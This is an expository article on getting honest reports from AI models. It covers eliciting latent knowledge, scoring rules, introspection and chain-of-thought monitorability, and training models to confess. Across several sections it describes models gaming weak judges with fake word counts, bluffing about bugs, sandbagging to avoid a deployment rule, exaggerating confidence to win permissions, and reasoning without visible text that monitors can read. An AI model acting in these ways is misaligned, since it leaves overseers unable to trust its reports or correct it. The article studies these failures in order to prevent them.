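Christiano and colleagues offer this as a counterexample to a training method and do not predict that every model will end up this way. They think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, but they wanted a method that works even in the worst case.

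One proposal for breaking the tie was to favour reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a possible world that fits the footage, then describe that world. Its answers would vary with the state without translating it.

### Why an incentive constraint cannot separate them

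Mechanism design seems to offer a better tool than hoping for the right generalisation, since its purpose is to make truth the best answer. Write z for the predictor's state, o for everything the developers can observe and R(r, o) for the reward that a report r earns. Honesty is incentive compatible if

R(true answer in z, o) ≥ R(r, o) for every report r.

The translator and the simulator send the same reports on the training scenes, so any condition that depends only on the reports holds for both or for neither.

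The problem is worse in the hard scenes, where two states can have identical footage even though the diamond is in place in one and gone in the other. For truth to be the only best answer in both states, R must be higher for "yes" than for "no" in the first state and higher for "no" in the second. But R depends only on the report and the footage, so each answer gets the same reward in both states and the two conditions cannot both hold. The developers can at most reward both answers equally, so the truth and the simulator's answer are both optimal.

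Bidders with different values want different things, so an auctioneer can set terms that lead them to choose differently. But a reporter trained only for reward has the same preferences whether or not the diamond is there. The revelation principle cannot help, because no mechanism with these rewards gives the reporter a strict incentive to distinguish the two states.

The reward has to depend on something that differs between the states. Suppose someone audits a fraction q of cases by opening the vault, and the report earns 1 if it matches what they find. In the other cases, it earns 1 if it matches what the labeller believes. When the labeller wrongly believes the answer is "yes", an honest "no" earns q on average and a false "yes" earns 1 − q, so the honest answer earns more only if q is above one half. But if the developers give no reward in unaudited cases, the honest answer earns q on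 average and the false one earns 0, so the honest answer earns more at any audit rate above zero.

This remedy relies on audits that the system cannot fool. Christiano and colleagues are reluctant to depend on extra cameras and sensors because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool those too.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of the evaluation during training and telling the model how good each evaluation is. In deployment, the developer asks for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This training gives the model examples of how answers should change as evaluation improves, but the examples don't guarantee that it will extrapolate to an ideal evaluator. It could instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly better than any it met in training, who might still be fooled.

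### Can models describe their own states?

The SmartVault argument concerns what training could produce, but experiments can show how much access existing models have to their own states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites two encouraging results from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues found that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and Burns and colleagues used unlabelled examples to find directions in a model's activations that track truth.

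In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider could not learn from its behaviour. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the same record of the first one's behaviour. If self-prediction were only pattern-matching on that record, both should do about equally well. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly just under half the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly about a third of the time. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. The test also covered only behaviour, so the model did not have to describe the activations behind its answers.

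Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested reports about activations more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Lindsey therefore knew part of the model's true state and could check the report against it. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials.

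If a model detects a concept only 20 per cent of the time it is present, a "yes" can be informative even though a "no" is very weak evidence. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the concept is present, and the model never raises a false alarm. If the model denies noticing anything, the inspector should lower the estimate only to 44 per cent (0.4/0.9). A developer could not fix this by penalising false denials, because a model that fails to detect its state has no better report to give.

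Another approach is to read the model's activations instead of relying on its own account. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These decoders could recover secret words that other models had learned to conceal. Nobody questions the model under study, so it gains nothing by lying. But the decoder is itself a learned reporter, and its trainers can grade it only on questions they can answer, so it might learn to guess what a person would expect the activations to contain instead of reading them. A developer can reduce this risk by planting known facts, as Lindsey did, and testing the decoder on kinds of facts it did not see in training.

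### Reasoning that leaves no text

Many developers use the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it already writes before an answer, as its report. This seems to avoid the need for introspection, because the text is part of the process that leads to the answer. The text reveals less when the model can work out more without writing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured this in successive models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A news account from 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures for mathematics. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems that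 earlier models in the tests could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not how long the models take.

An outside test, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes across a wider range of tasks. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To get a usable curve, the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. On the short-answer tasks, this assumption cut the estimate from about two and a half hours to 19 minutes.

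One result from the same test does not depend on the imaginary benchmarks. Astra answered 77 per cent of competition mathematics problems correctly without reasoning text, against 39 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. When the testers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no hint about the solution, so processing the extra text probably let the model do more computation, none of which appeared in words.

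The trend will probably continue. In research at OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*) found that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their underlying text prediction improves. Developers try to improve text prediction when they build a stronger model.

An empty chain of thought leaves the model nowhere to report how it reached its answer. The developer can ask for an explanation afterwards, but has no written reasoning to compare it with. The model could give a convincing textbook derivation regardless of the computation it carried out. Checking that the derivation is valid is often enough if only the answer matters, but a valid derivation is not evidence about whether the model considered something it shouldn't have.

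### When several reports are true

Even a perfect translation of a model's knowledge into human terms requires choosing which true descriptions to report. In the SmartVault example, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in categories such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". If the robber has put the diamond in a pack but has not yet left the vault, both descriptions are true. An owner told only that the diamond is inside the SmartVault will relax instead of calling the police.

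When several descriptions of a state are true, a rule against false reports gives the model no reason to choose the more useful one. If a less useful description earns a better outcome, the model can give it every time without lying. The simulation argument does not cover this choice, because it assigns each type one true report and hence one outcome. The developer can restore a single outcome for each state by giving all its true descriptions the same outcome, or by ranking them in advance, for example by asking first whether anyone other than the owner has the diamond.

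The same ambiguity appears in a revelation theorem for *token auctions*, which Duetting and colleagues introduced in 2023. In such an auction, two advertisers might jointly influence a generated text. Each has a language model with preferred probabilities for the next token, and each bids a single number. The auction combines the two sets of probabilities according to the bids and charges the advertisers.

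Suppose the choice is between two words. Advertiser A's model gives its preferred probabilities as 0.8 and 0.2, and B's gives 0.2 and 0.8. One possible rule averages them, using the bids as weights. If both bid 1, the words get 0.5 each. If A bids 3 and B bids 1, they get 0.65 and 0.35, closer to A's preference. Each advertiser reports a single number, its bid, instead of its full preference over probability distributions, which would be far too long to report for a real vocabulary.

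Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, restate the theorem and extend it from fractional bids to all real ones, with a proof largely written by a Gemini-based model. The theorem says that a mechanism with two properties is strategically equivalent to one in which a higher bid never gives the bidder a distribution it likes less. The properties are:

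- *Payment monotonicity*: a bidder pays more for one bid than for another exactly when it prefers the resulting distribution.
- *Consistent aggregation*: if one bid gets a bidder a better distribution than another against some set of rival bids, it never gets a worse one against any other set.

A revelation principle holds for the report format. Even if an auction responds to bids irregularly, the designer can relabel them so that a larger number always means more influence over the text.

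Woodruff and colleagues also correct the sign of the original payment formula. With suitable sampling, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have switched the chosen word in its favour, much as in a second-price auction. In the example, when A raises its bid from 0 to 3, the probability of its favoured word increases from 0.2 to 0.65, and A pays about 0.38 on average. This payment rule also requires a continuity condition that the relabelled mechanism may not satisfy.

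The extended theorem assumes a finite set of tokens, continuous preferences, and a technical condition on how the auction responds to bids. It also assumes that a bidder is never indifferent between two different distributions. This last assumption holds for what the original paper calls *robust preferences*, where a bidder prefers one distribution to another only if, for every token, the first is at least as close to the bidder's ideal as the second and not on the opposite side of it.

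Language models' preferences usually come from a loss function that reduces a distribution to one number, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a model's ideal probabilities for three words are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. By symmetry, the loss is the same for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as for 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The bidder is therefore indifferent between two bids that lead to these distributions, so the relabelling gives both bids the same number. But they produce different text, and the new mechanism cannot assign both texts to one bid. Breaking ties in a fixed order would violate the continuity assumption, and Woodruff and colleagues leave open whether another kind of rule would work.

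The theorem also takes each model's preferred distribution as given. It treats only the bid as strategic, so it does not guarantee that a model's stated probabilities match its preferred distribution.

### Reports in ordinary language

If numbers and checkboxes are too coarse, a designer can let agents report in their own words and have a language model interpret the reports. *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes mechanisms in which a language model reads all the reports, selects an outcome and sets each agent's payment. Under two conditions, truthful reporting is an equilibrium and its outcome is nearly optimal.

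The first condition is that, when the reports are true, the interpreting model picks an outcome worth at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible one, for some small δ. The second is that the agents' information overlaps enough to reveal any single lie. If the truth eventually becomes known, a lie must increase the interpreter's expected forecasting error, and each agent's payment falls as that error rises. If the truth never becomes known, a lie must make the set of reports look less consistent, and the payment rises with consistency. Agents must also care only about their payment, not the outcome.

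The proof relies almost entirely on the second condition, which in effect assumes that every lie lowers the score on which the payment depends. The proof then multiplies that score by a constant. The useful question is when real reports satisfy this condition.

In Della Penna's example, a designer wants to know whether two hidden bits, X and Y, differ. Three of the six agents each receive a hint about X that is right two times in three, and the other three receive equally reliable hints about Y. In a prediction market on whether the bits differ, no agent has a reason to trade first, because a hint about only one bit leaves the odds at 50 per cent. An interpreter that reads all six reports can take a majority vote on each bit and compare the results. Each vote is right about 74 per cent of the time, so the final answer is right about 62 per cent of the time. If one agent lies, that accuracy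 falls to about 54 per cent, so a payment based on it rewards the agent for honesty.

The same payment rewards a shared lie as much as honesty. If all six agents reverse their reports, both majority votes flip, and the answer to whether the bits differ stays the same. Each agent then does best by continuing to reverse its report, since an honest report would lower the accuracy. The designer gets equally good answers about whether the bits differ, but would be badly misled if they asked about X alone.

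This matters more for learned reporters than for people, because a developer may run many copies of one model. Copies share their training and therefore many of their errors, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent reporters. Six human simulators shown the same misleading footage would all report that the diamond is safe, and a reward for consistency would give each of them the full amount. An honest translator among them would receive less for disagreeing. Rewarding accuracy avoids this if the developer asks about each fact separately, so that errors cannot cancel, and later learns the truth. Like the second chance mechanism, the proposition does not cover a model whose report determines its own permissions.

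## Scoring reported beliefs and accounting for every other reward

Rewarding accuracy is simplest when the report is a probability and the developer later learns what happened. A well-chosen reward then makes the model's actual belief its single best report, whatever that belief is. But the best report depends on everything the model gains from reporting, and a developer who acts on the report usually gives the model something to gain besides the reward.

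### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* is a reward that depends on a stated probability and on what then happens. It is *proper* if its expected value is highest when the stated probability is the one the agent believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An agent that reports r receives

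−(r − x)².

If the agent believes that the event has probability p, it expects

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The report does not affect the last term, and −(r − p)² is zero at r = p and negative everywhere else. The best report is therefore p, and misstating the belief by d lowers the expected score by d².

In the first section, a model that believed 0.7 did best by reporting 1. Under the quadratic score, its expected score is −0.21 if it reports 0.7, −0.25 if it reports 0.9 and −0.30 if it reports 1. The quadratic score makes the truth this model's only optimal report, whereas the simulation argument made it one of many.

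*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) credits Savage (1971) with the general method for constructing proper scoring rules, in which every proper rule corresponds to a convex function of the belief. On a convex curve over beliefs from 0 to 1, each report r selects the tangent at r, and the agent's expected reward is the height of that tangent at its true belief p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no report earns a higher expected reward than r = p, whose tangent touches the curve at p. The curve p² gives the quadratic score, apart from an amount that doesn't depend on the report.

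*LLM eBay* (2026), which designs a marketplace for fine-tuned models, shows that the quadratic score tolerates some imperfections. Random noise in the reward does not change the best report if it averages zero and is independent of the report. If the form accepts only certain numbers, the best report is the one nearest the belief. For example, a model whose belief is 0.6 should report 0.5 if the options are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

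The derivation assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward. A risk-averse person would report a probability closer to 0.5 than her actual belief, because this narrows the gap between the good and the bad payment. Reinforcement learning fits the assumption better because it pushes up the average reward. However, some training methods divide rewards by their spread within a group of samples, and *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports that this changes how large the reward for honesty must be.

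The report must not influence the event used to score it. Suppose engineers review every software patch for which a model states a confidence below 0.8, and reviewed patches work 95 per cent of the time. A model that gives its unreviewed patch a 0.6 chance of working gets its best expected score by reporting just under 0.8. The review will probably make the patch work, so a higher number scores better as long as it still triggers the review. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) states the general condition that the outcome used for scoring must have the same distribution whatever the agent reports. The engineers could satisfy it by testing the patch before they review it and scoring the report on that test.

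A scoring rule also works only if someone learns the outcome. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes scoring rules, which take the true outcome as an input and elicit degrees of belief, from the problem of getting honest assertions of fact. For example, if nobody ever opens the SmartVault, no scoring rule can reward a truthful report about the diamond.

### Honest reports that are still wrong

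Neither honesty nor calibration implies the other. A report is honest if it matches the agent's belief. A set of reports is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right.

Suppose a model believes that each of 50 answers has a 0.9 chance of being right and each of another 50 has a 0.3 chance, and it is right at those rates. It then gets 45 + 15 = 60 of the 100 answers right. If it reports 0.6 every time, its reports are perfectly calibrated but all dishonest. Another model that reports 0.9 because it believes 0.9, but is right only half the time, is honest but badly calibrated.

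The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The constant report of 0.6 has an error of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Stating confidence at random gives 50 per cent. The quadratic score reflects both calibration and discrimination. In the example, it averages −0.15 for the honest reports and −0.24 for the constant one.

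None of these measures detects honesty directly, because nobody observes the model's belief. Training makes honesty harder to detect, because the quadratic score makes honest reporting optimal for a fixed belief but also pushes reports towards the observed frequencies over many examples. A well-calibrated model may have acquired better beliefs and be reporting them, or it may have learned a rule of thumb, such as giving 0.6 for long algebra questions, that has little to do with how it reached a particular answer.

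Honest reports can also contradict one another, because the score for each question doesn't depend on the reports for the others. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a quadratic score, then sampled several answers to the same question, at most one of which could be right. The models' confidences in these answers added up to about 1 on familiar questions, but often to more than 1 on unfamiliar ones.

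The format in which a model states its confidence also matters. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared formats under the same training method. On mathematics, the AUROC was 73.6 per cent with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 79.0 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 81.8 with probabilities. On general questions outside the training subject, words gave a smaller calibration error than probabilities, 24.1 percentage points against 32.8. If a model has no single belief, as with Denver's population, its honest answers to different wordings of a question may also differ.

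### A second reward for the same report

Suppose people trust confident answers more, and the model receives 0.2r for being trusted, on top of its quadratic score. It now expects

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + 0.2r.

The slope of this expression is −2(r − p) + 0.2, which is zero at r = p + 0.1. A model whose belief is 0.6 therefore reports 0.7. Exaggerating lowers its accuracy score by 0.01 and raises its reward from trust by 0.02.

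A developer who knows about the extra reward could subtract 0.1 from every report. This correction fails for beliefs above 0.9, which all lead to a report of 1. It also relies on the quadratic score, under which the exaggeration is the same for every belief. Under the logarithmic score, which rewards the agent with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the exaggeration is about 0.05 for a belief of 0.6 and 0.02 for a belief of 0.9.

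Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, give a general formula for small extra rewards. The exaggeration is roughly the slope of the extra reward divided by the curvature of the score at the true belief. The quadratic score has a curvature of 2, so a slope of 0.2 gives an exaggeration of 0.2/2 = 0.1. Making the accuracy reward ten times larger cuts the exaggeration to 0.01 but does not remove it.

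### When the report decides what the model may do

Lovén and Tarkoma mainly study an extra reward that the developer creates by acting on the report. In their model, an agent privately knows the probability p that its proposed action will succeed. It reports a probability and receives a strictly proper score once the outcome is known. Its chance of getting permission to act also depends on the report, and the agent values the permission itself.

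Suppose a success is worth 6 to the developer, a failure is worth −4, and passing the task to a person is worth 0. If the action succeeds with probability p, the developer gains from approving it when 6p exceeds 4(1 − p), or when p is above 0.4. Let permission be worth 0.09 to the agent, in units of its quadratic score.

If the developer approves every report of at least 0.4, an agent that believes 0.2 can claim 0.4 at a cost of 0.04 and collect 0.09. Every agent with a belief above 0.1 gets permission this way. The developer can correct for this by raising the bar to 0.7:

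| True belief | Cost of claiming 0.7 | Value of permission | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | No need to claim it | 0.09 | 0.8 |

An agent that believes 0.4 would lose exactly 0.09 in expected score by claiming 0.7, so it is indifferent between that and reporting 0.4. The developer now approves exactly the agents it should, but every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, so no formula can recover their beliefs from the reports.

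Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no approval rule avoids the conflict. The penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration is barely penalized. If the chance of permission rises at all with the report, an agent therefore gains more from a small exaggeration than it loses. If the chance jumps at some threshold, agents just below the threshold gain by claiming to be above it. Truth is optimal for every agent only when the chance of permission doesn't depend on the report.

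The developer can set the right bar without knowing how common each belief is, but must know how much the agent values permission relative to accuracy. If permission is really worth 0.16, a bar of 0.7 lets through every agent with a belief above 0.3. If it is worth more than 0.36, an agent with a belief of 0.4 gains by reporting even 1, so no bar can keep it out. The developer can then approve only some reports of 1. If permission is worth 0.72, for example, approving half of them reduces its expected value to 0.36. Only agents with beliefs above 0.4 then gain by reporting 1, but half of them do not get permission.

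### Why the revelation principle still holds

The revelation principle still holds by the simulation argument, even though the threshold of 0.7 produces a good outcome that no truthful approval rule can match. When an agent reports 0.5, the developer enters 0.7 on its behalf, grants permission and gives it the score for a forecast of 0.7. The agent receives exactly what it would have received by reporting 0.7 under the original rule, so telling the truth is optimal.

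This new reward is not the quadratic score of the number the agent stated. Lovén and Tarkoma's design fixes the score in advance and lets the developer change only the approval rule, so it does not allow the truthful mechanism.

They also describe every truthful direct mechanism in this setting as a proper score minus a deduction for approval, equal to what permission is worth to the agent. The simplest version keeps the quadratic score, approves reports of at least 0.4 and deducts 0.09 for each approval. This cancels the agent's gain from permission, so only accuracy matters and the truth is strictly the best report.

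The charge has to match what permission is worth to the agent. If the developer deducts only 0.05, permission is still worth a net 0.04, and agents with beliefs above 0.2 report at least 0.4. If the developer deducts 0.13, agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 report just under 0.4 to avoid permission. A developer may not know how much a model has come to value permission. Lovén and Tarkoma also point out that the developer cannot deduct the charge from an agent with no budget if earlier training has fixed its reward.

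When a bar already approves the right agents, the charge does not improve the developer's decisions. Honest reports matter when someone other than the developer uses the numbers. A clinician acts on the triage score itself, and a forecaster who averages many inflated reports gets an inflated average.

The revelation principle covers every possible reward rule, but the developer may not be able to use the truthful one. Kephart and Conitzer's conditions similarly depend on whether the designer may change payments. A developer who wants to rely on the principle should therefore work out the reward that the simulation requires and check whether anyone can provide it.

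### Training models to state their confidence

Damani and colleagues tested the quadratic score in reinforcement learning. Their reward is 1 for a right answer plus the quadratic score of the stated confidence. Because the reward combines the two, a model might give a worse answer to make its confidence easier to report.

With the quadratic score alone, it would have reason to. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right earns at best −0.21 on average, while obvious nonsense with a stated confidence of 0 earns a perfect 0. Adding the reward for correctness fixes this. An answer with a chance p of being right, reported honestly, now earns

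p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score would not work in the same place. An honest report on an answer with an even chance would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is again worse than nonsense.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 37 percentage points. Training with their combined reward gave 62.1 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 3 points. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the combined reward had a calibration error of 21 points, compared with 46 after training on correctness alone and 40 for the original model. An error of 21 points is still large for anyone relying on the model's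 reported confidence.

Improvements in calibration can fail to transfer to new subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports on a model from the same family, trained on trivia with the quadratic score as the only reward. Its calibration error fell from 42.0 to 15.7 points on trivia but rose from 32.2 to 33.3 on school mathematics, although its AUROC on mathematics improved from 53.8 to 66.9 per cent.

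Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that adding the rewards for the answer and the reported confidence into one sum makes the two goals interfere. They split each output into two parts, one for the reasoning and answer and one for the confidence, and reward each part separately. Each reward adjusts the model only through the text in its own part. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and its average over five mathematics tests.

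| Training reward | AIME accuracy | AIME calibration error | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 40.0% | 51.5 | 57.4% | 37.2 |
| One sum for both (Damani and colleagues' method) | 32.8% | 22.4 | 56.5% | 13.9 |
| Separate rewards | 41.6% | 18.8 | 60.8% | 12.8 |

The single sum loses only about 1 point on average, so the 7-point loss on the AIME, which has just 30 problems, overstates its effect. Separation still does better on every measure. When Ma and colleagues removed separation from their method, average accuracy fell from 60.8 to 57.3 per cent and the calibration error doubled to 25.8 points.

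Their theorem about optimal confidence assumes a strictly proper score, but their reward for confidence is not strictly proper. They penalise the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a weighted average of whether this answer was right (1 or 0) and the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. Suppose 70 per cent of the attempts are right and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones minimises the average distance by stating 0.85. With a squared penalty it would state the average target, 0.7. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of mixed target and prove that, under strictly proper scores, the optimal confidence is still the probability of being right.

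The right reward may also fail to change the reports much. Wang and colleagues found that, before training, models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5 per cent of their responses, and that training rarely corrects confidence values a model never produces. They trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and compared its results on an easier and a harder mathematics test. Accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on the harder test, but average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. Calibration error fell during training, but discrimination did not improve.

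Wang and colleagues remedy this by showing the model examples spread across the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. With the same reward, this cut the average calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects.

### Rewarding a claim that nobody checks

A scoring rule needs an outcome for every report, but some claims can be checked in only one direction. For example, a test can show that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models under rewards with this flaw. The model earns a fixed amount for calling a program correct, whether or not it is, and a second amount for calling it buggy, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails.

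One of their models supplied a valid input in 73.5 per cent of its attempts. If both amounts are 1, its expected reward is 0.735 for honestly reporting a bug and a guaranteed 1 for bluffing. Honest reporting has the higher expected reward only when the second amount is more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times the first.

This simple threshold predicted most of their results. In tests of small open models on code, logic problems and school mathematics, no run above the threshold ended in a collapse of honesty. Honesty collapsed in most runs well below it, but a few runs just below it recovered because the model became better at supplying evidence during training.

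Too large a reward for admitting bugs can lead a model to report bugs in correct programs. When honest reports earned on average three times as much as bluffs, the two code models called only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs correct.

In one of the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations before training. The classifier could still recover the true answer after the model had stopped reporting it. Training had therefore changed the model's reports without erasing the information, so this was a failure of honesty and not just of calibration.

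### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different kind of report. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, OpenAI prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades this *confession* for honesty alone. The grade never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task keeps the reward it gained by cheating and earns more by admitting it.

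Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those with no misbehaviour. If the model broke its instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess to 8.8 per cent of the violations.

The confession reward is not a scoring rule, because the judge lacks a true account of what happened. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect honesty. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10 per cent of the time, while a trick passes them 50 per cent of the time. Training then favours the trick. Even if the confession judge accepts a false denial half the time, a confession earns more as long as the judge accepts it more often than that. This should be easy when the model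 can point to the trick in its own code.

OpenAI tested this reasoning by using the same weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly all of the failures.

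This is encouraging evidence about misbehaviour that is easy to point out. For a subtle fault, the judge may have to check the whole answer to catch a false denial. If it accepts false denials 95 per cent of the time and truthful confessions 90 per cent of the time, the model earns more by denying. The method therefore depends on the judge accepting truthful confessions more often than false denials, which could change as models become better at hiding faults. Because the format is fixed, a model may also answer every question honestly and never mention a problem that nobody asked about.

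OpenAI rewarded confessions separately from answers but used the same weights for both, so training the confessions also changes the model that writes the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the main model answers, so training the reporter cannot alter the main model's behaviour. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in shared weights, because the confessing model has access to the internal computation behind its answer.

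Neither arrangement controls how the developer uses the report later. If a developer restricts models that confess, a model that values its permissions has the same reason to deny as it has to sandbag. The remedy in both cases is a reward that makes up for the lost permissions.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training and found that the model became more likely to admit most kinds of misbehaviour. The exception was a test of sandbagging, where confessions appeared to get worse. In this test, the model learns that its developer will not deploy it if it scores above 50 per cent. In most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to avoid triggering the rule.

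## Measuring the gain from misreporting when the strategy is not optimal

The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describe the simulation argument as a pact in which the designer promises that, if bidders report honestly, it will bid for them as they would in equilibrium. A designer who copies a trained model's strategy may not be able to keep that promise, because training can stop at a strategy that is not a best response. An agent may then gain by lying, so the designer needs to measure that gain.

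### The approximate argument

An agent's regret is the difference between the payoff it gets and the best payoff it could have got from the choices open to it. Suppose that no type of any agent has a regret above e in the original mechanism. In the notation of the simulation argument,

u(t, g(m, others)) − u(t, g(s(t), others)) ≤ e for every type t and every message m.

The message s(r) that the designer enters for a report r is one of the messages m, so the inequality already covers it:

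u(t, g(s(r), others)) − u(t, g(s(t), others)) ≤ e.

Therefore, no agent can gain more than e by lying. Setting e to zero gives the ordinary revelation principle. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves this version for payoffs averaged over the other agents' types. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) applies the same reduction to a seller whose buyer accepts any choice within e of the best.

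### Bids that are too high

In the first-price auction with two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid is half the value. Suppose training has instead left both bidders bidding 0.7 of their values. The designer copies this strategy and enters 0.7r for a bidder who reports r. If the rival is truthful, a bidder with value v expects

(v − 0.7r) × r.

For a bidder whose value is 0.6, this gives:

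| Report | Bid entered | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (true) | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.108 |
| 0.55 | 0.385 | 0.55 | 0.118 |
| 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.129 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.117 |

The bidder's best report is v/1.4, which brings the bid back to half the value. This report gains the bidder about 0.057v², so e is about 0.057, the gain for a bidder with value 1.

If the trained bidders bid a fraction k of their values, with k at least one half, the gain is v²(2k − 1)²/(4k). Small errors in the strategy therefore matter much less than large ones. Training that lowered k from 0.7 to 0.55 would cut the gain to about a thirteenth of its original size.

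The conversion can make a deviation much easier to find when the original messages are complicated, though in this auction lowering a report is no easier than lowering a bid. Suppose a model has learned to haggle over ten rounds, and no change to a single offer helps because a tougher opening offer works only if the later offers are tougher too. In the direct mechanism, a buyer who reports a lower value may shift all ten offers at once. The better strategy was available before, so e is the same, but now the buyer can find it by adjusting one number. A designer who concluded that e was small because the model never found an improvement in the original game could therefore be wrong.

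### Describing oneself to a proxy

People already use something close to a direct mechanism when they delegate to software. An advertiser tells a bidding program what a sale is worth, or a user tells a language model what to buy, and the software acts on that description. Dube asks when people do best by describing themselves honestly to the software acting for them.

The proxy is a fixed rule that turns each description into an action, so the person can get only the actions it would take for some description. Its *within-range regret* is the difference between the payoff from the best of these actions and the payoff from the action that follows an honest description. Dube proves that this equals the most the person can gain by misdescribing what she wants, because choosing a description amounts to choosing one of these actions. The result also applies to a model that reports to a developer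 who simulates its strategy, with the simulation as the proxy.

Within-range regret can be smaller than ordinary regret, so a small gain from lying is not evidence that the proxy plays well. Suppose a proxy bids 0.7 of the reported value but never less than 0.35, against a rival who bids 0.7 of her own value. A person with value 0.6 would like to bid 0.30, but the closest she can get the proxy to bid is 0.35, which earns 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. That is 0.017 more than she earns by reporting truthfully, whereas a bid of 0.30 would earn her 0.021 more. A proxy that ignored reports and always made the same bid would give nobody a reason to lie, though it would serve most people badly. Dube found that within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret in 58 per cent of 60,000 randomly generated games.

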